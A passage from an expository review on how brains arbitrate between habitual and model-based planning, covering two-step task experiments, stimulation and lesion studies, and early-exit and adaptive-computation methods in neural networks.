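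The weakest part of the rule is its assumption that planning returns exact values. When an animal meets a completely new task, its habit system is very uncertain, so the VPI is high, but its planner has no information about the task either. The animal would do better to try things out than to plan. The assumption can also fail after a sudden change in the rules, while the planner's model is still out of date. The rule also misses the effect of verbal instructions, which can make a person's planning much more accurate without changing the habit system's distributions, and so without changing the VPI.

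The rule therefore has no term for the reliability of planning, which is central to Lee and colleagues' model. To test this, Keramati and colleagues propose briefly training a rat to find food in one arm of a maze, then making its planner less certain by placing it in that arm a few times with the food missing or delivered at random. Their model predicts that the rat will still head for the same place when it starts from the opposite side. If it instead repeats the turn it learned, the planner's uncertainty must affect arbitration.

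### The two-step task

Experiments with people often use the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and four colleagues introduced in 2011. In a popular version, the player chooses one of two spaceships, which then flies to a red or a purple planet. One ship goes to the red planet 70% of the time and to the purple planet 30% of the time, and the other ship has the opposite odds. Each planet has two aliens, and the player chooses one, who gives either a piece of treasure or nothing. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly and independently between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

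The two kinds of control lead to different choices after a rare flight. Suppose a player takes the ship that usually goes to the red planet, lands on the purple one and finds treasure. Model-free control makes the player more likely to take the same ship again, because reward followed that choice. Model-based control makes the player more likely to take the other ship, because it is more likely to reach the purple planet.

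| Last flight | Treasure? | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Yes | Same ship | Same ship |
| Rare | Yes | Same ship | Other ship |
| Common | No | Other ship | Other ship |
| Rare | No | Other ship | Same ship |

People's choices usually mix the two patterns. Researchers estimate the mixture by fitting a weight w to each person's choices, where 0 means purely model-free and 1 means purely model-based. The weight applies only to the choice of ship, because once the player has landed, there is nothing left to plan and both systems give the aliens the same values.

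### Planning that earns nothing

In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated players with different values of w, the weight given to planning, and found that the amount of treasure they earned hardly depended on w. This held across a wide range of learning rates and levels of randomness in choice.

Suppose the best alien on the red planet gives treasure 60% of the time and the best on the purple planet gives it 40% of the time. The ship that usually flies to the red planet then has a 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 chance of leading to treasure, compared with 0.46 for the other ship. Choosing the better ship therefore raises the chance of treasure by only eight percentage points.

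Kool and colleagues trace the problem to five features of the task:

- The aliens' chances of paying are too similar.
- They drift so slowly that habit can keep up.
- Rare flights take the planner to the wrong planet.
- With two aliens on each planet, both planets often have a reasonably good one.
- A single win or loss carries little information about an alien's true odds.

Changing any one of these five features did little to strengthen the link between planning and reward. Kool and colleagues simulated all 32 combinations and found that the link was by far the strongest with all five changes. They report that it became about 230 times stronger, but the original link was so close to zero that this ratio means little.

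The new version starts each trial with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other to the purple planet. Each planet has one alien, who gives between −4 and +5 points, and this reward changes quickly. A model-based player who finds a good reward on the red planet immediately knows that both ships that fly there are worth taking. A model-free player learns this only for the ship they took.

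Kool and colleagues recruited 406 people online to play one of the two versions and analysed the choices of 381. Among the 184 who played the new version, those with higher w earned more (r = 0.55), whereas the correlation was negligible among the 197 who played the original (r = 0.10). The fitted line for the new version rises from 0.58 points per trial for a purely model-free player to 1.25 for a purely model-based one. (The paper reports this as a 215% increase, but it is about 115%.) Attentive players might both plan more and earn more for other reasons, so the correlation alone does not prove that planning raised earnings. The simulations make that explanation less likely, because w could vary in them while everything else stayed the same.

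Players of the new version also planned more, with a median w of 0.48 compared with 0.27 in the original, as one would expect if people plan more when planning earns more reward. However, the new version also has predictable flights and possible losses, and Kool and colleagues acknowledge that either might encourage planning without any weighing of costs and benefits. Players also did some planning in the original, although a strict cost-benefit arbitrator should stop planning altogether when it earns nothing. Kool and colleagues suggest that players may bring expectations from everyday life, where planning is more often useful, or may assume from their training on the ships' routes that they are supposed to use that knowledge.

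### Stakes and mental effort

Changing the stakes within a task gives a clearer test than comparing two tasks. In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) ran two experiments and multiplied rewards by five on some trials. People planned more on those trials, but only when planning was more accurate than habit. If larger rewards simply made people try harder, they would have planned more even when planning and habit were equally accurate.

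In their review chapter, Kool and colleagues explain such results by proposing that the brain tracks the average reward each system earns in a task and subtracts a penalty from the model-based average. Unlike the 2011 rule, this comparison applies to the task as a whole, and the penalty covers mental effort as well as time. People do seem to avoid mental effort. In a 2010 experiment by Kool and others, participants chose between tasks that needed different amounts of cognitive control (the ability to override automatic responses), and they strongly preferred the less demanding ones.

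Under the VPI rule, higher stakes can also favour planning, but only if the cost of planning does not rise in proportion. Suppose again that A is valued at 10 and B at 9, with a standard deviation of 1 for A. The VPI is 0.08, below the cost of 0.2, so habit controls the choice. If the stakes are five times higher on this trial alone, the VPI rises to 0.42 and planning is worthwhile. But if every reward in the session is five times larger, the reward rate also rises, which raises the cost to 1.0, and habit stays in control. A fixed cost of effort would not grow with the rewards, so higher stakes would favour planning in both cases. An experiment that raised the stakes for whole sessions could therefore help distinguish the cost of time from the cost of effort.

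Planning also competes with other mental work. In *The Curse of Planning*, Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013) had people play the two-step task while a second task sometimes occupied their working memory. As Kool and colleagues describe the design, participants on those trials had to remember two numbers that differed in value and in printed size. After seeing the outcome of the two-step trial, they had to say which side of the screen had shown the larger value or the larger print. Under this load, their choices of ship were strongly model-free and showed virtually no sign of planning. The balance shifted from trial to trial, depending on whether the second task was present.

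The load may make planning take more effort, so that the arbitrator chooses habit, or it may leave too little working memory to plan at all. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and because planning earns no extra reward in the original task, participants lost no reward by giving it up. People plan more when the stakes are higher, which suggests that they do choose between planning and habit, at least when they have working memory to spare. If they always planned when they could, a larger reward would not lead them to plan more.

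The role of dopamine is less clear. Keramati and colleagues propose that the steady background level of dopamine represents the average reward rate, so that when dopamine is higher, time spent planning forgoes more reward and habit is favoured. But in 2016, Kool and colleagues found only one study that had increased planning in the two-step task, and it had done so with drugs that boost dopamine. These drugs may affect learning and memory as well as the estimated reward rate, so the study does not refute the proposal, but it does not support it either.

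### Learning which strategy pays

People may also learn from experience when planning is useful, without being told what is at stake. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When models matter* with 140 psychology students, using the version of the task with two pairs of spaceships. If the same pair keeps appearing, a player can do well by repeating whatever choice just worked. If the pairs alternate, the player has to use what they learned about the planets from one pair to choose between the ships in the other, which requires knowing where each ship goes.

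In the first 125 trials, the pair changed on 80% of trials for one group of students and repeated on 80% for the other. The students weren't told this. In the next 125 trials, the pair changed half the time for both groups. In this second phase, the group that had seen frequent changes had an average w of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the other group. The difference is modest (d = 0.4, or four tenths of a standard deviation), but the second-phase trials themselves can't explain it, because both groups had the same mix of pairs.

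The evidence depends heavily on the fitted model. When Held and colleagues looked directly at whether players returned to a planet after a better or worse reward than expected, the groups did not differ reliably. The incentive to plan was also weak. In simulations of the first phase, w correlated with reward at only 0.17 when pairs usually alternated and 0.04 when they usually repeated. The students earned course credit, with no bonus for points. It is a little surprising that such a weak signal would teach anyone how much to plan, and the result needs a replication in which the raw choices also show the effect.

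If this result holds, it suggests that arbitration is partly a learned tendency. An arbitrator that recalculated costs and benefits from scratch on every trial should stop treating the two groups differently once their tasks became the same. Held and colleagues note that, in other work from their laboratory, people learned such tendencies slowly and seemed to have difficulty unlearning them.

### Planning part of the way

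Everything so far treats planning as something the brain either does or doesn't do for a given action, even when the final choice blends the results. But a planner can also look a few steps ahead and stop. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this "plan-until-habit". The brain simulates the first k steps and then uses the stored habit value of the place it has reached:

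value = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × (best habit value at that place)

Each r is a reward the planner expects along the way, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a route brings rewards of 2 and 1 in its first two steps, then reaches a place with a stored habit value of 5. With k = 2, the route is worth 2 + 0.9 + 4.05 = 6.95. If k is 0, the formula gives pure habit, and as k grows it approaches full planning. But the planner will miss any recent change beyond the last step it simulates, because the stored value may be out of date.

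The planner in the 2011 simulations searched three steps ahead and used habit values for the steps beyond that, so its answers were less exact than the rule assumed.

The two-step task can't reveal intermediate depths, because its first choice allows only full planning or none. Keramati and colleagues therefore added a step. Players made two choices in a row, each with a 70% chance of the usual result and a 30% chance of a rare one, and ended in one of four places. Only one of the four contained a reward. It stayed there for about five trials on average before moving to another. After a rewarded trial, the three strategies predict different first choices:

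| First and second transitions | Full planning (k = 2) | Plan-until-habit (k = 1) | Habit (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

A player using full planning aims for the final place that contained the reward, while one using plan-until-habit aims only for the middle place, whose stored value has just gone up, regardless of how they got from there to the reward.

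Thirty students took part, half with 2 seconds for each response and half with 700 milliseconds. In both groups, the models that best explained the first choice combined full planning with plan-until-habit, without pure habit. The group with less time relied more on plan-until-habit (p < 0.01). The raw choices mostly supported this result. Signs of full planning were stronger in the group with more time, after both rewarded and unrewarded trials. Signs of plan-until-habit were stronger under time pressure after rewarded trials (p = 0.034), but not after unrewarded ones (p = 0.9).

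The players could not have got the same results by planning only one step ahead and ignoring later steps. The first step gave no reward, so a one-step planner without habit values would have valued both options at zero and chosen at random. People who relied more on plan-until-habit for the first choice also relied more on pure habit for the second, which suggests that some people consistently plan less far ahead than others.

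With only 15 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. The results show that people plan less deeply when they have less time, but because the experimenters set the time limit, they don't show that people stop planning when another step isn't worth the time and effort. To test that, an experiment would have to let people take as long as they like and vary how much they could gain from each extra step.

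## How strong is the evidence that brains arbitrate between two systems?

The idea that brains arbitrate between habit and planning combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Choices mix the two strategies.
- The mixture changes to suit the situation.
- A particular brain circuit controls the change.

A person could mix habit and planning in the same proportions all their life, with nothing adjusting the mixture. The mixture could also adapt without a dedicated circuit, for example if each system's output grew stronger as that system's uncertainty fell.

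Most people's choices in the two-step task show signs of both strategies, which supports the claim that people use a mixture. *Gaze data reveal distinct choice processes underlying model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, an eye-tracking experiment with 43 people, reports that the two strategies involve different choice processes. The original task is less useful for studying how people adapt their strategy, because planning earns almost nothing extra in it, as Kool and colleagues showed. Experiments that change the benefit of planning are more informative. In some of these, people planned more when the stakes were higher.

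The first evidence for a circuit, the prefrontal reliability signals, is correlational. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* (Miranda, Butler and colleagues, 2026) reports signatures of both kinds of learning in rhesus monkeys. These signatures are evidence that both computations take place, but they don't show that anything chooses between them.

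### How a planner can be mistaken for a mixture

In the two-step task, researchers take a general tendency to repeat a rewarded choice (the "reward effect") as a sign of model-free control, and a tendency to do so that reverses after rare transitions as a sign of model-based control. These interpretations are right only if participants who plan understand the task correctly.

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare came to doubt this evidence by accident. Their essay, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, describes a task they designed to study habits. Rewards had negative effects on people's later choices that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain, so Feher da Silva and Hare concluded that participants had misunderstood the task. They rewrote the instructions as a story with a physical cause for each event, expecting less confusion. To their surprise, the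 signs of model-free learning disappeared as well.

*Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018), a conference poster, gives early figures for two such stories, one about magic carpets and one about spaceships, tested on groups of 21 and 24 people. The median weight on planning was 0.76 with the carpets and 0.79 with the spaceships, compared with 0.39 among the 17 participants in the original 2011 study. The odds of reward and of rare transitions were the same as in that study, so planning was no more useful for earning rewards. The published paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020), concludes that well-instructed people make mostly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence.

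They also simulated players who always planned but used a wrong model. One type learned quickly from common transitions (a learning rate of 0.8) and slowly from rare ones (0.2), like a person who dismisses a rare flight as a fluke. Another wrongly believed that one of the options in the first choice halved the value of whatever it led to. The standard analyses classified both types as mixtures of habit and planning.

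A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose each planet has one alien, both aliens start with a value of 0.5, and treasure counts as 1. Each ship reaches its usual planet 70% of the time, so a planner's preference for repeating the last ship is:

preference = 0.4 × (value of that ship's usual planet − value of the other planet)

| Last flight | Treasure? | Preference if both learning rates are 0.8 | Preference if the rate after rare flights is 0.2 |
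|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Yes | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| Common | No | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Rare | Yes | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Rare | No | +0.16 | +0.04 |

With equal learning rates, the effects of treasure after common and rare flights cancel out. With unequal rates, the preference averages +0.06 after treasure and −0.06 without it. The analysis counts this difference as habit, although the player stores no value for either ship.

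The simulations show that the mistake is possible, and the poster also reports some evidence that it happened with real players. In the spaceship version, different opening displays could have the same meaning. A model-free learner attaches value to the particular options it chose, so a reward should have less effect when the next trial shows a different display. The effect was about the same whether or not the display changed, as one would expect from planners with a mistaken model.

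Researchers can also mistake a habitual player for a planner. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) shows through simulation that model-free strategies can "masquerade as being model-based" under certain conditions. Suppose an alien on the red planet often gives treasure for a long time. A habitual player comes to prefer the ship that usually goes there, and keeps choosing it after the many common flights that end in treasure. When the player occasionally takes the other ship, most of the treasure comes after a rare flight to the red planet, and the player then returns to the preferred ship. The player therefore repeats a choice after treasure on a common flight and switches after treasure on a rare one, as a planner would, but without using a map.

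### What instructions change

A preregistered replication in Madrid used the magic carpet story with 59 students and still found a mixture of the two strategies. The fitted weight on planning was clearly lower than in the original carpet group (p = 0.002). The results did not change meaningfully when students who answered a question about the task incorrectly were left out. On this evidence, good instructions do not reliably produce pure planning.

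The replication is weaker evidence against the misclassification argument. The reward effect, the usual sign of habit, was not significantly larger than in the original data (p = 0.18). The reliable difference was that the Madrid students showed less planning. A questionnaire also doesn't detect every kind of wrong model, since a student can answer all the questions correctly and still learn too little from a flight that seems like a fluke.

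A second Madrid group, also of 59, always saw each option in the same place on the screen, whereas the positions varied at random for the first group. The reward effect was larger in the second group (p = 0.039, one-tailed), which would make sense if habits attach to particular movements. However, the fitted weight on planning hardly differed between the groups, so the comparison is weak evidence that the reward effect measures habit.

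Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, initially gave 67 healthy volunteers almost no instructions for a simplified two-step task. The volunteers played sessions of 300 trials without knowing how their first choice affected what came next. In the first session, they tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward, with no detectable difference between common and rare transitions to the second step. By the third session, only 10 of the 67 showed statistically reliable planning.

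The volunteers had learned something about the transitions, however. In the first session, they pressed the second key after 399 milliseconds on average when the transition was common and 514 when it was rare. They were preparing for the usual transition but not yet using it to choose. Haste doesn't seem to explain their model-free choices, because 20 other people who played a slower version also began by choosing that way.

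Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues then explained the task to 41 of the 57 volunteers who had not been planning. In the next session, 21 of these 41 planned, compared with 1 of the 16 who received no explanation. So instructions have a large effect on planning, as the carpet and spaceship experiments suggested. But people without instructions behaved much like simple model-free learners. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also fitted the choices with three kinds of planner that had wrong models of the task, and all three fit worse than any of the standard models. This counts against the misclassification account but doesn't rule it out, because people without instructions could hold many other wrong beliefs.

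Together, the experiments make it likely that model-free learning influences some people's choices, especially when the task is unfamiliar. The usual estimates of the size of that influence are less trustworthy, because they depend on what participants believe about the task and on whether the analysis accounts for those beliefs.

The rise in planning after an explanation is also poor evidence of arbitration. A person with no model of the task can't plan, however useful planning would be. Once an explanation supplies the model, planning can increase even if the arbitrator's rule has not changed.

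### Stimulating the prefrontal cortex

Experimenters can test whether a brain region affects the balance between habit and planning by changing its activity and observing what people choose. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) did this in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*. They used theta-burst stimulation, rapid bursts of magnetic pulses that can reduce activity in the cortex below for at least 20 minutes. Twenty-five people played the two-step task on three days. Before each session, the experimenters stimulated the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe), the same area on the left, or the top of the head as a control. They chose the sequences of reward odds in advance, partly to avoid the long runs that can make habit look like planning.

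Planning was weaker after stimulation on the right than after the control condition (p = 0.01), while model-free control did not change significantly (p = 0.20). Stimulation on the left had no overall effect, although people with less working memory relied less on planning after it. The direct comparison between right and left was not significant (p = 0.13), so the evidence that the right side matters is stronger than the evidence that it matters more than the left.

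Some of the same researchers then tried to strengthen planning. Smittenaar, Prichard and colleagues (2014), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, passed a weak current through the scalp above that region, which should make the cells below more excitable. Twenty-two people had one session with the current and one with a sham procedure, and neither they nor the experimenter knew which was which. The current had no detectable effect on planning (p = 0.87) or on model-free control (p = 0.19). The researchers estimated at least a 60% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, so they could easily have missed one. The result is also consistent with the 2013 experiment, because weakening a region may impair planning even if stimulating it doesn't improve planning.

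Neither experiment targeted the area that Lee and colleagues had identified with brain imaging as a possible arbitrator. Bogdanov, Timmermann and colleagues (2018) targeted this area, on the lower outer side of the right frontal lobe, in *Causal role of the inferolateral prefrontal cortex*. They divided 65 people into four groups, which received inhibitory stimulation, excitatory stimulation, sham stimulation or no stimulation.

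Everyone then did a task that resembles outcome devaluation. They learned which of two buttons opened each box. Each box had a fruit pictured on the lid and a fruit worth points inside. Later, some of the fruits inside lost their value, and participants had to leave those boxes closed. Pressing the button anyway was a "slip of action", much like a rat pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

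The inhibited group made about twice as many slips as the other groups, although all four had learned the task equally well and could still report which button went with which fruit. Excitatory stimulation had no effect, perhaps because people who received no stimulation already made few slips. Bogdanov and colleagues tested 17 of the 65 people after reviewers questioned the sample size, but they report that the main effects were already significant in the first 48.

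Stimulation clearly increased slips only in trials that either habit or planning could control. If it had just made button presses harder to hold back, slips should have increased in every type of trial. But the effect in the other two types fell just short of significance (p = 0.087 and p = 0.090), and the difference between types was only narrowly significant (p = 0.037), so stimulation may still have caused a general problem with holding back.

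### A damaged planner or a disturbed arbitrator?

Even a reliable shift from planning to habit would not show that the stimulated region is the arbitrator. Suppose planning gives ship A an advantage of 2 over ship B, habit gives it an advantage of 1, and the arbitrator gives planning a weight of 0.6. Planning then contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the choice, and habit contributes 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The invented cases below differ in what the stimulation does:

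| Case | Planner's advantage for A | Weight on planning | Influence of planning | Influence of habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stimulation | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Weaker planner | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Disturbed arbitrator | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Weaker planner, and the arbitrator responds | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Brain stimulation can reduce the influence of planning by weakening the planner or by disturbing the arbitrator, and the reduction can be the same size in both cases. Measuring the influence of habit separately helps, because it increases only if the weight given to each system changes. But a healthy arbitrator should rely less on a planner that has become unreliable, so habit would gain influence even if the stimulation didn't directly affect the arbitrator.

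In the 2013 experiment, planning weakened without a significant increase in model-free control, which looks more like impaired planning than a change in arbitration. Smittenaar and colleagues suggest that the stimulation may have disrupted part of the planning process, making its predictions less certain and so reducing their influence on behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex contributes to planning, but little evidence of where arbitration happens.

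Bogdanov and colleagues chose to inhibit this region because it may help arbitrate between the two systems, and they suggest that inhibiting it stopped the arbitrator from suppressing habit. They acknowledge that the region may instead take part in goal-directed control directly, and that their task did not measure arbitration. They also applied the stimulation before participants learned the task, so it could have changed what participants learned. Results from stimulating habit circuits can also be hard to interpret. According to *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, magnetic stimulation of the left premotor cortex improved accuracy both on trained responses and in devaluation tests. Because accuracy improved on both, the result does not show whether stimulation affected habit itself or the control of habit.

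The strongest stimulation evidence for an arbitrator comes from a 2019 experiment by Weissengruber and colleagues, in which opposite currents over the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex shifted control between habit and planning in opposite directions. This makes a general side effect of stimulation unlikely. However, the currents could have produced the same result without affecting an arbitrator, if one improved planning itself and the other impaired it. A more decisive experiment would also test planning in a new task, where people have no habits yet. If stimulation left planning intact there but changed how often people used it elsewhere, impaired planning would be a poor explanation for the change.

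A March 2026 conference abstract, *Prefrontal Neuromodulation Restores Model-Based Control in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, raises the same problem in a clinical setting. Gao, Tadayon-Nejad and Cockburn tested 32 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and 30 without it on a modified two-step task, and applied electrical currents over the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex. Without active stimulation, the people with OCD planned less than the comparison group. The excitatory current increased their planning but had no effect on the comparison group, and the inhibitory current did not significantly change planning in either group. The abstract gives no effect sizes.

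Gao and colleagues conclude that people with OCD may have a problem with arbitration. Their results only partly fit those of Weissengruber and colleagues, because the inhibitory current did not reduce planning. They also report that after rewards changed in value, the excitatory current made people with OCD more flexible but made the comparison group less flexible, which should not happen if the current simply gave planning more weight.

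The 2022 experiment with few instructions suggests another explanation for reduced planning in OCD. Among 46 people with the disorder, experience alone did not increase planning, but explaining the task increased it about as much as in healthy volunteers. They could evidently plan once they had a model of the task, so they may have trouble learning one from experience. That would reduce planning even if their arbitrator worked normally.

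### Brain lesions in monkeys

Researchers can also compare animals with damage to different brain regions. If damage to one region weakens a single learner and damage to another disrupts the adjustment between learners, this helps to distinguish the learner from the arbitrator. In *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025) report such a difference in monkeys, but the two learners they studied are not habit and planning. One associates reward with a picture, and the other with an action, here an eye movement to the left or right. Both are model-free because they rely on values learned from past reward.

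In each block of 80 trials, a monkey chose between two new pictures on opposite sides of a screen. In some blocks, one picture was more likely to bring a reward wherever it appeared, and in others, one side was more likely to, whichever picture was there. The monkey had to work out which rule applied, and the better and worse options swapped at some point in the middle of the block.

Four monkeys had lesions of the amygdala, another deep brain structure involved in learning about reward, and three had lesions of the ventral striatum. Six monkeys without lesions served as controls. The monkeys with ventral striatum lesions did worse than the controls when the picture mattered, but not detectably worse when the side mattered. This is the pattern one would expect if the lesions weakened picture-based learning. The monkeys with amygdala lesions did worse than the controls under both rules.

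Woo and colleagues then fitted a model that shifts weight between the two learners as their reliability changes. In the controls and the monkeys with ventral striatum lesions, the weight moved towards picture-based learning when the picture mattered and towards action-based learning when the side mattered. In the monkeys with amygdala lesions, it drifted towards picture-based learning under both rules. Woo and colleagues conclude that the amygdala helps shift control towards the learner that suits the current rule.

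The model estimated each learner's reliability from the value that learner had assigned to the chosen option. This fitted the monkeys' choices better than estimating reliability from the size of recent reward prediction errors. Suppose a picture is rewarded 80% of the time, and the picture-based learner correctly values it at 0.8 while the action-based learner values the chosen side at 0.5. When the reward fails to appear, the picture-based learner has the larger error, 0.8 compared with 0.5, and looks less reliable even though it is right. It still looks more reliable if judged by assigned value. Recent errors may therefore be a poor guide to reliability in tasks where the better option often goes unrewarded.

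The different effects of the two lesions are better evidence for separate learning and arbitration processes than a shift after stimulating one region. But the groups were very small, and the result depends on the fitted model, which infers the weight from choices. A lesion is also permanent, so other parts of the brain may adapt to it. Even if the result holds, it does not show that the amygdala arbitrates between habit and planning.

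### Are there only two systems?

If the brain also arbitrates between learning about pictures and learning about actions, the choice between habit and planning may be only one case among several. Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn argued in 2020 that dividing learning into model-free and model-based systems can distort research questions. They see the two as algorithms and think researchers have been too confident in treating each as a separate mental process. Learning also depends on things like working memory and how a person represents the task, which don't belong to either side alone. They recommend studying these components directly.

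The two processes may also work together. Moran, Keramati and colleagues report in *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment* that model-based inference can guide what the model-free system learns. Someone who doesn't know which of two earlier events led to a reward may be able to infer this later using a model, and the inference then affects which stored value changes. In such a case, the stored value already reflects some model-based inference, so a single weight between habit and planning does not fully describe the choice.

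Model-free control in the two-step task may not be the same thing as habit. Practice makes rats' lever pressing habitual, but *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* reports that practising the two-step task had little effect on that balance in people. In a 2015 experiment by Claire Gillan and others, people's model-free control in the task did not correlate with how habitual they were in an outcome devaluation test. Some devaluation tests may be insensitive to habits in people, which could explain the missing correlation. Until researchers resolve this, a lower weight on planning in the two-step task is not enough to show that a person has stronger habits.

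## How can a neural network decide to stop computing early?

Engineers can design a neural network's arbitrator themselves, whereas neuroscientists have to infer the brain's from choices, scans and lesions. The simplest designs compare one number with a threshold.

A deep neural network processes an input in layers, each of which uses weights learned in training to transform a list of numbers from the layer before it. After the last layer, a classifier scores every possible answer, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. An ordinary network runs all its layers on every input, so a sharp photograph of a cat takes as much computation as a blurred one.

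In early exit, engineers add classifiers after some intermediate layers. Each classifier produces the answer the network would return if it stopped there. A halting rule determines whether to return that answer or run more layers.

### Stopping when an intermediate answer looks certain

An early example is BranchyNet, which first appeared at a conference in 2016. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, added side exits to three image-recognition networks and measured the certainty of each exit by its entropy:

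entropy = −Σ p × log(p)

The sum includes a term for the probability of each possible answer. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and it is highest when every answer is equally likely. If the entropy at an exit is below that exit's threshold, the network returns the most probable answer. A designer could instead have the network stop when the top probability is above, say, 95%.

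One of the three networks, a 110-layer ResNet, had exits after its 2nd and 37th layers, with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.2. With invented probabilities, a photograph of a cat might go through it like this:

| Exit | Cat | Dog | Frog | Entropy | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.3 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.2 | Return "cat" |

The network skips the last 73 layers. The measured results for the three networks were:

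| Network | Task | Accuracy without exits | Accuracy with exits | Left at exit 1 | Speed-up (CPU, GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 99.20% | 99.25% | 94.3% | 5.4×, 4.7× |
| AlexNet | Small photographs | 78.38% | 79.19% | 65.6% | 1.5×, 2.4× |
| ResNet | Small photographs | 80.70% | 79.17% | 41.5% | 1.9×, 1.9× |

In the ResNet, another 13.8% of images left at the second exit and 44.7% went through every layer. Images therefore went through an average of about 55 of the 110 layers, which fits the measured speed-up. Teerapittayanon and colleagues trained all the exits together and found that this reduces overfitting, so the small gains in accuracy for the other two networks don't show that stopping early improves answers.

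The selected thresholds ranged from 0.0001 for AlexNet's first exit to 0.3 for ResNet's. An entropy threshold therefore does not correspond to a fixed error rate, and engineers have to find a suitable one for each network.

### Learning when to stop

A network can also learn its own stopping signal. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. In his method, known as ACT, the network produces a halting value between 0 and 1 after every step, and it stops when the running total reaches 1 minus a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, it stops at 0.99:

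| Step | Halting value | Running total | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The network stops at step three and gives that step the remaining weight, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so that the weights add up to 1. The output is a weighted average over the steps. If the three steps produce 4, 7 and 9, the network returns 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.5.

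The computation cost is the number of steps plus the remainder, here 3.2. Training then minimises:

total loss = prediction error + τ × computation cost

Here τ sets the size of the penalty for computing. The number of steps is a whole number, so a small change to the weights usually leaves it the same and gives training no signal. The cost therefore includes the remainder, which does change. If the first halting value rises from 0.3 to 0.4, for example, the cost falls to 3.1. Once the first two values add up to 0.99, the network stops after two steps instead of three and the cost drops suddenly. Graves's training method ignores these jumps.

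A network tends to compute for as long as it can if there is no penalty for extra steps, and stops after one step, like an ordinary network, if the penalty is too high. In one of Graves's tests, networks had to work out whether a list contained an odd number of ones. Ordinary networks were wrong almost 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while networks with ACT and a penalty of 0.03 or less were wrong less than 5% of the time on average. With intermediate penalties, the number of steps also grew roughly in line with the difficulty of the list. On a sorting task, the best setting cut the error rate from about 12% to 6% but used roughly nine times as much computation. Graves considers the method's sensitivity to the size of the penalty a weakness.

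A badly chosen penalty can also fail to discourage extra computation. In a variant, Graves treated each halting value as a probability of stopping and penalised the expected number of steps. A network could then set the first value to 0.98, just under the stopping point, the next eight to 0, and the tenth to 1. It would run ten steps, but the expected number would be only 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18. Graves's networks learned this kind of pattern and made the last step's output so large that it dominated the average despite its tiny weight.

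*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) made two main changes. First, each halting value is the probability of stopping at that step, given that the network has not already stopped. With values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the chances of stopping at steps one, two and three are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.14, which leaves a 0.21 chance of going further. Second, the network returns the output of the step at which it stops instead of an average, so a huge output at an unlikely step can no longer dominate the answer. Because stopping is random, the same input may get a different number of steps on another run.

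Second, Banino and colleagues replaced the penalty per step with a target distribution of stopping times, whose average the designer selects. This average is easier to set than τ. On the odd-or-even task, a network with a target average of ten steps settled at about three, and training failed only when the target was roughly one. PonderNet and a comparable network with ACT both solved all 20 tasks in a question-answering set, but PonderNet used 1,658 steps and the network with ACT used 10,161.

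Learned halting has an advantage over an entropy rule when an input is unpredictable. Graves also trained networks to predict the next character in Wikipedia text. Extra steps barely improved the predictions, but the networks took more of them at the spaces between words and at the ends of sentences. They took no extra steps on ID numbers, which more computation could not help them predict. Their predictions there had high entropy, so an entropy rule would have run every layer without improving them.

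### Separate exits for each token

Language models normally run all their layers for every token, although some tokens are much easier to predict than others. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduced CALM, a method that lets a model stop at a different layer for each token.

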